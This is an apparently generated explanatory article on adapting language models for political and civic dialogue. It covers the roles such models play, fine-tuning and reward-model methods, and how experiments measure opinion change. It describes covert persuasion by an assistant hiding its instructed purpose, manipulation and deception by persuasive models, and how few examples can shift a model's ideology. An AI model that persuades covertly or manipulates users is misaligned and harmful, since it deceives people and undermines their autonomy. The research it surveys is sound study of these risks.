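# Fine-tuning language models for political and civic dialogue, and the risk that they shift opinion

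## Political dialogue models: what they are and how their influence is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about topics such as taxes and elections. A political dialogue model is a language model that someone has adapted, through further training or written instructions, to discuss political and civic issues with people over several turns. For example, a campaign might use one to argue for its candidate, or a city council might use one to explain a referendum. These conversations can change what users think, sometimes by design and sometimes as a side effect, and researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of people to measure how much.

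### Four roles

Political dialogue models differ mainly in what counts as a good conversation. An example policy question is whether a city should charge private cars to enter its centre on weekdays.

An advocate argues for one side and succeeds when the user moves towards it. If a user complains that the charge is "just another tax on people who drive to work", an advocate for it might reply, "The money pays for buses, and the people who still have to drive get emptier roads. If your trip were ten minutes shorter, would you feel the same?" Most experiments on AI persuasion study this role. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had commercial chatbots argue about the minimum wage and about college tuition for immigrants without legal status. A written instruction was enough to put the chatbots in this role. In the first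 of the two experiments, they agreed to persuade in every conversation.

A debating opponent argues against the user's position to give the user practice in defending it. If a student writes "I'm for the charge, it will cut traffic," the model might reply, "A cleaner on the early shift pays the same as a banker. What do you say to her?" If the student opposed the charge, the model would defend it. The exercise has worked if the student argues better afterwards, whatever they end up believing. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a chatbot with a similar role. The researchers assigned it a party identity and a position on the issue, and it opened the conversation and responded to each participant's opinion from that standpoint.

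A balanced explainer describes both sides of a dispute and lets the user decide. If asked whether the charge is a good idea, it might answer: "Supporters expect less traffic and cleaner air. Opponents say the cost falls on people without good bus service. Much depends on how the city spends the money." This kind of model is judged on even-handedness, which means treating opposing positions with equal quality, depth and willingness to help.

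A mediator talks with people who disagree with each other and looks for wording they can agree on. Suppose one resident wants the charge because her son has asthma, and her neighbour drives a van for a living. The mediator might write to both: "You both want fewer cars idling on the ring road, and neither of you wants tradespeople to carry the cost. Could you both back a charge that exempts work vehicles?" A mediator can influence the outcome too, because it can draft a compromise that is closer to one side's position than the other's.

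These roles describe a model's purpose, which can be quite different from its effect. A model built to explain may also change people's opinions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked people to treat six ordinary chatbots as discussion partners and gave the chatbots no side to argue. Opinions on policy proposals still shifted relative to a control group.

### From a general model to a specialised one

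Every such model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue a party manifesto or a pub argument, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone stay in a role. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it shapes how the model converses.

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer collects example conversations and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it produces similar replies. The role the model learns depends on the examples. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 general conversations to turn raw models into ordinary chat partners, and 9,270 especially persuasive ones to try to turn chat partners into persuaders. One weakness of SFT is that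 the model learns to imitate the whole transcript, and the training doesn't identify which sentence changed the reader's mind.

A reward model is a second model that reads the conversation so far and a candidate reply, then scores the reply by a predicted outcome such as opinion change or user approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 persuasive conversations. A developer can use the scores to train the dialogue model by trial and error (reinforcement learning), or can leave its weights unchanged and send the best-scoring of several drafts (best-of-k selection).

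Preference optimisation, in its common forms DPO and IPO, trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message, without a separate scorer. The developer marks one reply in each pair as better, and training makes it more likely relative to the other. "Better" can mean more convincing, more balanced or more acceptable to both neighbours, so the same method can train a model for any of the four roles.

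An operator can also steer a model without changing its weights by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. A prompt costs almost nothing, takes effect at once and can include facts about the user. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT's prompt included the question under discussion and the answer the participant had just chosen. Prompts also work on commercial models whose owners keep the weights private. Hackenburg and colleagues could not apply SFT to many of those models, but they could prompt them and choose among their replies. Prompts are also easier to audit, because an auditor who obtains one can read any instruction to argue for one side, whereas such a bias can't be read directly from changes to billions of weights.

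Fine-tuning can teach a model patterns that nobody has put into words, which a prompt cannot do. From thousands of transcripts, the model can pick up choices about timing, tone and which objection to answer first. Fine-tuning can also optimise directly for a measured result, and it can weaken habits from earlier training, such as refusing to take sides, that an instruction may fail to override. The new behaviour is then present wherever someone runs the model, including on a laptop if the model is small and open.

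Prompts are also less dependable. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, recommend prompting to discourage manipulation because it is simple and requires few resources, but warn that it can be fragile and unpredictable. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested an instruction to argue from information, copied verbatim from Hackenburg's experiments. It made Claude and Grok models more persuasive and GPT models considerably less so, apparently because the models were trained differently.

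Users usually can't see a chatbot's prompt or training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate the wider worry that a company could steer millions of people by changing a chatbot's prompt or training. Grok's insertions were easy to spot, but a slight preference for some sources over others would be much harder to notice and would take measurement to find.

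### Measuring a change of opinion

The crudest way to measure influence is to ask people whether the chatbot changed their mind. About 44% of participants in Hewitt and colleagues' study said it had, but such answers don't reveal which way opinions moved or give a reliable measure of how far. Most researchers therefore ask people for their opinion before and after the conversation. Participants might rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 or answer a short set of questions. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), they answered three policy questions both times.

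Asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation is not enough to measure a model's influence, because opinions also change for other reasons. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to talk with the persuasive model (the treatment group) or not to (the control group), so that the two groups are similar on average in party, age, stubbornness and everything else. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average opinions afterwards.

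In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand residents rate their support for the car charge from 0 to 100. Half then talk with a language model that argues for the charge, and the other half chat with the same model about cooking.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the advocate | 42 | 54 | +12 |
| Talked about cooking | 42 | 47 | +5 |

The persuasive effect is 54 minus 47, or 7 points. A study with only the first row would have reported 12 points, including 5 that had nothing to do with the model's arguments. The survey may have made people think harder about traffic, or participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. If the study had recruited only opponents of the charge, some ratings would also have risen without any persuasion, because some people would have given an unusually low first answer and a more typical second one.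 With real samples, the two groups' starting averages seldom match exactly, so researchers adjust the result for each person's first answer, which also makes the estimate more precise.

The same problem appears in real data. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether conversations with chatbots spread opinions further apart. The spread showed a statistically significant increase from the same people's earlier answers, but the difference from the control group was not significant. Without a control group, they could have concluded that chatbots polarise their users.

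Measured influence also depends on what the control group does. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an earlier experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and others, the control group saw no message. Chen and colleagues showed most of theirs an unrelated video. An active control has people chat with the model about something harmless, which was travel in Hewitt and colleagues' study and impressions of autumn in Velez and colleagues'. Comparing against such a group excludes the effect of merely talking to a machine. This mattered especially for Hewitt's team because half of their topics concerned rules for chatbots, and ten minutes with a chatbot could change someone's views on those rules whatever the conversation was about.

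Studies report their results in different units, so comparing the numbers directly can mislead. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the residents' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 7 points is 0.28 standard deviations. In a more divided city with a standard deviation of 35 points, the same 7-point effect would be 0.20. "Percentage points" is ambiguous too. Hackenburg and colleagues use it to mean distance along a 0 to 100 scale. Chen and colleagues recoded a five-point scale so that any support counted as 1 and everything else as 0, and their percentage points therefore measure the change in the share of people who express support.

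An effect can look much larger when reported as a change in votes than as a change in average opinion. In a study by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. That equals 0.49 points on their five-point scale, or about 12 points if the scale is stretched to run from 0 to 100. On one item, a payment of $1,500 a month, the team also counted supporters as yes votes and everyone else as no votes. By that count, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The shift in votes can be larger because people near the midpoint need only a small push to cross it.

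With 500 residents in each group and a spread of 25 points, chance alone gives the car-charge result a margin of error of about three points either way. That is too wide to distinguish a good persuader from a slightly better one, so studies comparing many models need very large samples. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 76,977 participations by 42,357 people, some of whom took part in more than one experiment.

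Participants who skip the chat or leave early can also bias the results. Suppose 100 of the 500 residents assigned to the advocate never open the chat. Excluding them would undo the random assignment, since people who avoid a political argument probably differ from people who welcome one. The intent-to-treat effect compares the groups as assigned, including people who never opened the chat. Velez and colleagues report this effect for an assistant that argued covertly, so their figure includes users with whom the assistant never found an opening to raise the subject. Other participants leave before giving their final opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants this way, somewhat unevenly across conditions. They reran the analysis as if none of the missing people had changed their opinion, and their main results held.

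An opinion recorded a minute after a conversation may reflect politeness or a fact that the person will soon forget, so some teams ask again later. Velez and colleagues did this after three weeks in a side experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues did it after a month in their first study. People who return for the later survey may not be typical, so Hackenburg's team compared the immediate and later effects only among those who returned.

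### Persuasion and manipulation

A 7-point effect could come from an advocate offering sound evidence or from one frightening people with an invented crime wave. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how a belief is changed. Rationally persuasive output gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair a person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation. An advocate that tells a driver "everyone on your street already supports this", without knowing whether they do, manipulates him through false information and pressure to conform.

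Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws nearly the same line between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. DeepMind's category of manipulation is wider because it includes guilt appeals that contain no false statements.

The distinction also separates two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, and even honest argument can cause it. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who develops an eating disorder after an AI system persuades them, with good reasons, to eat more healthily. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, which damages a person's autonomy even if the conclusion is right. On this view, a model that used fearmongering to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory would still wrong them, although other considerations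 might outweigh the wrong.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", since a single message often mixes both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites medical evidence and also shames the client about his body. Political advocacy poses a more awkward problem, because they list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can do harm, yet an advocate's job involves leaving out the other side's best points. People accept this from a campaigner who is open about their role, but they have much less reason to accept it from a model they take for a neutral explainer, even if both use identical sentences. This makes the covert assistant in the experiment by Velez and colleagues a hard case. It could make a fair point about basic income and still hide that it had been instructed to make it. Whether that counts as manipulation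 depends on whether a concealed purpose misrepresents the information, which the definition does not settle.

A user could in principle inspect each claim a model makes, but hardly anyone would. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the average conversation lasted nine minutes, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the prompt asked for facts.

Models can also produce falsehoods that nobody asked for. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* used a prompt that told the model to be as persuasive as possible but never to fabricate evidence or deceive. Such instructions do not guarantee accuracy. Commenting on a separate set of election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). Many accounts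 of manipulation require intent, which is hard to establish in a language model. El-Sayed's definition of manipulative output depends only on the text's likely effect, so testers can apply it, but it puts some unintentional errors in the same class as lies.

Hewitt and colleagues try to get around the problem by comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts, and researchers record opinions before and after. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as deliberation did, its influence looks more defensible, and the two sets of shifts did correlate across 65 proposals. But the underlying mechanisms may differ, as Hewitt's team caution. A model could, for example, use a misleading statistic to bring people to the conclusion they would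 have reached in a deliberative poll.

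## Training data: what different political conversations teach a model

The examples used for supervised fine-tuning largely determine how a model will argue. Each example pairs a context with the reply the model should learn to give. For the car charge, the context might be a resident's complaint, and the reply might be a stranger's insult, a patient counterargument, a minister's speech or an answer written by another model. The model learns the reply's position, tone and length together, even if the developer wanted only one of them.

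### General chat

Most fine-tuning begins with everyday requests, such as help with a cover letter, each followed by a good answer. These examples teach a model to take turns and follow instructions. Few are political, but those few can lean mostly one way. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. About 2.5% of its post-training documents leaned left or right, compared with an average of 5.4% in the pretraining collections the team studied. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining collections.

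A developer who adds general chat for fluency may therefore add some politics too. When Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a general instruction set chosen as a neutral baseline, its answers moved left (*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, 2024). In Ceron's study, the positions in a model's training documents correlated strongly with the model's own positions across eight policy issues (0.88 on average). For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 before post-training, so most of the lean was probably already there. But eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that different documents would have changed the model's positions.

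Logs of real conversations also contain little argument. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million public chatbot conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them. In those political conversations, users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and only a small minority stated an opinion. Such logs are suitable for training a model to give balanced explanations, but a model meant to debate users needs examples of users pushing back, and the logs contain few.

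### Replies on social media

Social media has plenty of pushback. A training example from it is either a post and a reply, or just the reply with a label for its style. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) tested what a model learns from two very different sources of this kind. They later presented the work at LREC, a language-resources conference (Churina and Jaidka, 2026).

The first source was about 16,800 Twitter replies to members of the US Congress. The second was about 8,700 posts from political threads on ChangeMyView, a heavily moderated Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Expert annotators had labelled the posts for justification (giving reasons), reciprocity (engaging with other people) and incivility. The experiment focused on reciprocity and used subsets of 2,900 tweets and 1,400 Reddit posts. Of the reciprocal posts, 43.9%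 on Twitter and 29.5% on Reddit contained uncivil language.

Churina and Jaidka fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one on Twitter data, one on Reddit data and one on both. They then extracted keywords from posts the models hadn't seen and asked each model to write an argument from them. They compared these arguments with the human posts and with the output of the untuned model, which received either instructions alone or instructions with a few sample posts (few-shot prompting). Perspective, an automated scorer from Jigsaw and Google, estimated how likely a reader would be to find each text respectful, compassionate, curious or toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1.

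| Source of the text | Respect | Compassion | Curiosity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Model tuned on Reddit | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Untuned model, Reddit samples in prompt | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| People on Twitter | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Model tuned on Twitter | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Untuned model, Twitter samples in prompt | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

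On respect and compassion, each tuned model scored close to the human posts it learned from. On toxicity, the Reddit model had the highest average of the three, and the model tuned on both platforms scored 0.18, slightly below its human posts. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which calls the Reddit model safer and says cross-platform training amplifies toxicity. Churina and Jaidka also describe the Reddit model's increase in toxicity over human posts as a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), but the averages and spreads they report imply about 0.2. The detailed scores are better evidence against the Twitter data, because models tuned on it did worst for incoherence and personal attacks.

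A second set of measures rated how far each argument agreed or disagreed with another viewpoint, from 0 to 12. All three tuned models averaged about 8 for disagreement, much like the human posts, while the untuned model stayed below 2, so training on either platform taught the model to disagree. The Reddit model acknowledged the other side more than the Twitter model did (1.6 against 0.7), but less than real Reddit users (2.1). Churina and Jaidka call the Reddit model's arguments structured but rigid, meaning that it reproduced the forum's formal manner with less flexibility, and they suspect over-specialisation. This judgement is mostly qualitative. Their counts of how often each model appealed to outside authority might have supported it, but two of the paper's tables give conflicting figures.

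Asking for politeness reduced direct attacks but left sarcasm and incoherence largely in place. One "polite" output began "Let's start a conversation and share ideas" and ended with a hashtag calling someone a crook. Other outputs were courteous but had little substance. Removing uncivil posts from the training data didn't reliably improve the arguments. Few-shot prompting gave the lowest toxicity on Reddit, and on Twitter it also did better than fine-tuning, so a developer with a small, noisy dataset may get better results by putting a few good examples in the prompt than by fine-tuning. These results come from GPT-3.5, an old model, and newer ones may respond differently to both methods.

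In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) deliberately sought partisan data. They collected comments and replies from sixteen subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), including r/trump, r/IncelTears and r/conspiracy, and used them to fine-tune Llama 2, an open model. They ran the tuned and untuned versions with and without a prompt that named the post and subreddit and asked for an engaging, thought-provoking reply. Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments without knowing which replies a person had written. The tuned model with the prompt averaged 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.71 for the human replies.

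Credibility in this study meant sounding human, and a gap of 0.16 among sixteen raters is weak evidence that the model sounded more human than real users. The study did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's opinion. The most provocative replies (4.03) came from the untuned model with the prompt, which suggests that the prompt did more than the partisan data to make replies inflammatory. The study would also be hard to repeat because its training details are inconsistent, with one processor and three passes through the data in one passage but eight processors and two passes in another.

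### Debates and arguments with a recorded result

On ChangeMyView, the person who posted an opinion awards a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. This gives a rough record of which replies were convincing, which Twitter lacks. A training example can then contain the original post, a reply that won a delta and one that didn't. According to *I understand your perspective* (2026), the standard collection holds 20,626 posts and 1.26 million comments, all written before 2016. It is therefore free of chatbot-written text, but a model trained on it also learns political arguments from a decade ago.

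Training on these labels can push a model towards single speeches. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) excluded cases where the poster changed their mind only after further back-and-forth, so that each delta could be credited to one argument. This left 2,262 posts. The exclusion makes sense for studying arguments, but it discards the follow-up turns that are most useful for training a dialogue model. Forum users have also volunteered to have their minds changed, so what works on them may not work on people who only want information, such as a bus timetable. *ToMAP* (2025) trained its persuaders on 18,200 ChangeMyView examples and tested them partly on topics from args.me, a collection of more than 380,000 arguments from four debate websites.

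Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a dataset with a more direct measure of persuasion. Each entry contains a claim, an argument written by a person or a model, and a reader's agreement with the claim before and after reading the argument, on a scale from 1 to 7. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) counts 3,939 entries. Individual ratings are noisy, so *Persuasion Index* (2026) treats an argument as successful only if agreement rose by more than one point.

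In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested whether these data make a model more persuasive. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the claims and arguments, then gave it preference training on pairs of arguments for the same claim whose effects on readers had differed by more than two points. They had 835 Americans read either a neutral text or model-written texts on ten issues, such as enlarging the Supreme Court. The fine-tuned model moved opinions 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model at an earlier stage, when its only extra training had been on conspiracy web pages. Preference training added only 0.03 standard deviations.

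The measurements of opinion change, which seem to be the most valuable part of the dataset, gave no detectable benefit. Fine-tuning used the arguments without these ratings, and only the preference stage used them. One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that the two arguments in a preference pair often had different readers, so a good argument could lose because its reader was stubborn. The result may not carry over to conversation, because participants only read texts, and GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral one.

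Datasets of whole conversations are now appearing. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and four chatbots over four weekly sessions, on climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. The dataset is much smaller than the one used to train Hackenburg's reward model, and its measure of opinion change is self-reported.

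### Speeches and party statements

Parliamentary records supply fluent text with a known political source. In *ParliaBench* (2025), each training example gives the speaker's party and the section of the debate as context, adds an instruction such as the question before the house, and uses the speech as the reply. A model trained this way learns to match a party's views and follow parliamentary style. That is useful in a model built for advocacy, but a speech to a chamber is a poor example of how to answer a worried member of the public.

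A model can also use the party label as a shortcut. *Language Models Learn Metadata* (2024) found that a simple classifier could predict with 80% accuracy, from the party alone, whether a speech supported or opposed a motion. A dialogue model could learn the same pattern, opposing the car charge because its label is "Conservative" and adding reasons afterwards. It would then be unreliable wherever a party is divided or has changed its position.

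Even before fine-tuning, models handle some parties better than others. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes earlier work on the European Parliament in which models translated speeches from traditional left and right parties better than speeches from the radical left, the far right or the Greens. Voting-advice questionnaires avoid some of this unevenness because every party gets the same questions. Developers can also aim for finer distinctions than left and right. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning separate models for five political positions.

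### Synthetic dialogues

Many developers now have a strong model write the training examples. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used this method to train two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, toward a political ideology. The source material was posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning parts of Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, discarded posts that were low in quality or didn't match the intended ideology, then wrote an instruction that each remaining post could plausibly answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples.

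Models tuned on those examples picked up the intended politics and the sloppiness of the posts. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, one replied, "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy", though the second sentence is closer to a reason for disagreeing. So the team had the larger model write two replies to each instruction, one expressing the desired ideology and one opposing it. Preference optimisation on 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs produced longer, more orderly answers with the intended slant.

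Training on contrasting pairs can change more than a model's ideology, however. In one right-leaning example, the question is how to check the credibility of sources. The preferred reply relies on primary documents, like-minded think tanks, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected reply cross-checks several outlets and consults fact-checkers. Training on that pair makes the model less likely to cross-check, as well as less likely to mention the New York Times. A developer who wanted only a conservative voice would need pairs whose replies differ in politics but show equal care with evidence.

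Agiza's team measured the shift with a political quiz and GPT-4's ratings of answers to five questions, two of which are identical in the published list. In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, Reda described the goal as overriding a model's training with "about a day on a laptop computer". The published runs, however, used a data-centre processor. Reda added that the team still had to test whether such models could change people's minds.

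### How little data is enough, and how far the shift spreads

Very few examples can change a model's politics. Chen, He and colleagues had GPT-4 write left- and right-leaning answers to questions on six topics. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 answers about gender and sexuality clearly shifted its views on economics and race, although 100 right-leaning answers barely moved its neutral stance on immigration. A thousand partisan answers still had a substantial effect when mixed with about fifty times as many general ones. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) puts the minimum lower, at two to three dozen examples.

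Training examples can shift a model's political answers even when they don't look political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers to economics questions, using either a free-market or a left-leaning version. They then asked about unrelated topics, such as criminal justice, and had another model rate the political leaning of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the free-market version moved answers 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning version moved them 0.17 to the left. Fine-tuning on 50 answers about workplace policy that emphasised diversity and structural causes moved the model 0.15 to the left. Fine-tuning on 100 conversations about songs that expressed a taste for country music also moved its answers to the right.

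Few-shot prompting with the same economics examples produced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other topics, particularly with the right-leaning examples. This is a reason for developers who want a narrow stance to prefer prompting. Mixing in an equal amount of general data helped unevenly, leaving significant differences in two of ten areas for the right-leaning model and in all ten for the left-leaning model. The effects were smaller on some tests, including an established set of survey questions, and in a smaller open model.

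Other experiments found shifts without a clear direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, expected a model fine-tuned to favour coastal teams to become liberal and one fine-tuned to favour Southern teams to become conservative. The political answers of both models changed substantially, and in similar ways. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often moved quiz scores whatever the training text was about. Perhaps almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's political answers, and the shift takes a consistent direction when the examples suggest a recognisable kind of person. Graham's team saw some of this general shift too, since even their balanced economics data moved the model slightly right. A developer should therefore compare a political model with both the original and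 a model tuned on similar neutral data.

Research on the models' internals offers a possible reason for the spread across topics. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, compared left- and right-tuned versions of four open models and found that some units responded to politics in general and others to a single topic. Copying the general units' activity from a right-tuned model into the original moved its answers to the right across topics. Freezing those units during fine-tuning reduced the spread by about 20%. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) identified a single direction inside Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text, and strengthening or removing it changed what the model wrote. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that ordinary alignment training leaves this partisan structure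 intact beneath neutral-sounding answers. If that is right, a small dataset can shift a model's politics by drawing on partisan structure from pretraining, without having to teach an ideology from scratch.

### Whose words, and with whose permission

The people in these datasets don't represent the general public. People who reply to a senator on Twitter are unusually engaged and often angry, and people who post on ChangeMyView enjoy argument. The tone a model learns also depends on when the data was collected. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political conversations with chatbots in the United States became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, with no comparable change elsewhere.

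Filtering also affects which conversations a model learns from. Removing uncivil posts depends on someone's judgement of what is uncivil. One of Churina and Jaidka's examples of incivility is a Reddit post in which a person explains that their opinion reflects their experience as a Black American, and the excerpt contains no insult. A filter that relied on that label would delete what this person says about their experience. One example can't show how often this happens, but developers could check by reading a sample of the posts a filter removes and comparing who wrote them with who wrote the posts it keeps. Automated filters like PoliTune's need the same check, because they use a model to select the posts that count as properly conservative or progressive.

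Consent varies even among the public chat collections that Zu used. WildChat's contributors agreed to have their conversations collected and released in return for access to ChatGPT. Users of LMSYS-Chat accepted a website's terms. ShareChat's conversations came from links that users had made public, and a person who shares a link with friends may not expect the conversation to end up in a dataset.

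Removing names only partly solves the problem. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that a person's earlier opinions and demographic details tend to help a model guess their other beliefs, with moderate accuracy. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports a similar ability in its title. A resident who asks the council's chatbot about the car charge might mention her son's asthma, her street and her shift pattern, and reveal her politics without stating them. She agreed to share these details to get an answer, so the council should ask her separately before using her conversation to train the next version.

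## Training objectives that reward changing minds

Training needs examples and an objective, which is a formula that turns a model's output into a number. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise or lower that number. Developers have made opinion change part of training in four ways: they pick successful conversations for a model to imitate, compare pairs of replies, score several drafts and send the best one, or let the model practise on simulated listeners.

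### Imitating successful conversations

Supervised fine-tuning works on pairs of a context, written x, and a reply, written y. Dalmiere and colleagues give the standard loss, which training tries to make as small as possible. For one example it is

$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and p_θ is the probabilities the model assigns with those weights. The reply has n tokens (words or pieces of words), and y_t is the token at position t. Training minimises the average loss over all the examples. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token in the example. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3.

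This formula has no term for anyone's opinion, and it treats a greeting the same way as the sentence that persuaded the reader. A developer who wants to use SFT to make a model persuasive has to do it through the choice of examples.

### Comparing two replies

Preference optimisation gives the model a contrast to learn from. Dalmiere's team used IPO (identity preference optimisation), which tracks how much more likely a reply y has become since this stage of training began:

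$$s(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference probabilities, p_ref, come from the model as it stood before this stage, so a fraction of 2 means that training has doubled the reply's probability. Each example now has a winning reply, y_w, and a losing one, y_l, and its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

The difference between the two values of s measures how far training has shifted the model towards the winner. Training again minimises the average loss over all the examples.

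The loss reaches zero when that shift equals 1/(2τ), where τ is a positive number that the developer chooses. If τ is 0.5, the target is 1, so the winner's odds against the loser should grow by a factor of about 2.7. A larger τ sets a smaller target and keeps the model closer to its starting point. DPO, the method that IPO modifies, has no fixed target. Its loss keeps falling as the shift grows, so training for a long time on a few pairs can move the model far from its starting point.

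Measured persuasion affects training only by determining which argument in each pair is labeled the "winner" and which the "loser". A pair whose winner moved its reader three points more than the loser has the same target as a pair with a six-point difference.

### Choosing among several drafts

A reward model can use the size of the effect. It gives each draft a score, r(h, y), where h is the conversation so far and y is the draft. In best-of-k selection the dialogue model writes k drafts, and the system sends

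$$y^{*}=\underset{y\,\in\,\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}}{\arg\max}\; r(h,y),$$

which is simply the draft with the highest score.

The benefit depends on how much the drafts differ and on how well the scorer can tell them apart. Suppose that the drafts' true effects and their scores both follow bell curves. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true effects, and let ρ be the correlation between scores and true effects, from 0 for pure guesswork to 1 for perfect prediction. Compared with a randomly chosen draft, the expected gain is

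$$\text{gain}=\rho\,\sigma\,e_k,$$

where e_k is how far the best of k random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. For 12 draws it is about 1.63, and for 20 it is about 1.87.

If an advocate for the car charge writes 12 drafts whose effects have a standard deviation of one point, choosing among them with a perfect scorer gains 1.63 points on that turn. Using a scorer with a correlation of 0.3 gains about half a point. If the drafts are near copies, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the weaker scorer yields only a tenth of a point. Writing 20 drafts raises the gain by 15% in each case, and even 100 drafts would raise it by only about half. A developer would usually do better to vary the drafts or improve the scorer.

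Selection does not change the speaker's weights, so if the operator switches the scorer off, the model returns to its earlier habits and politics. Selection also limits how far the model's behaviour can change, because picking from 12 drafts makes any particular reply at most 12 times as likely. A reply that the model would almost never write therefore remains rare. Training the weights has no such limit. Selection takes extra computation, because every turn requires 12 drafts and 12 scores.

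### Testing imitation and selection on people

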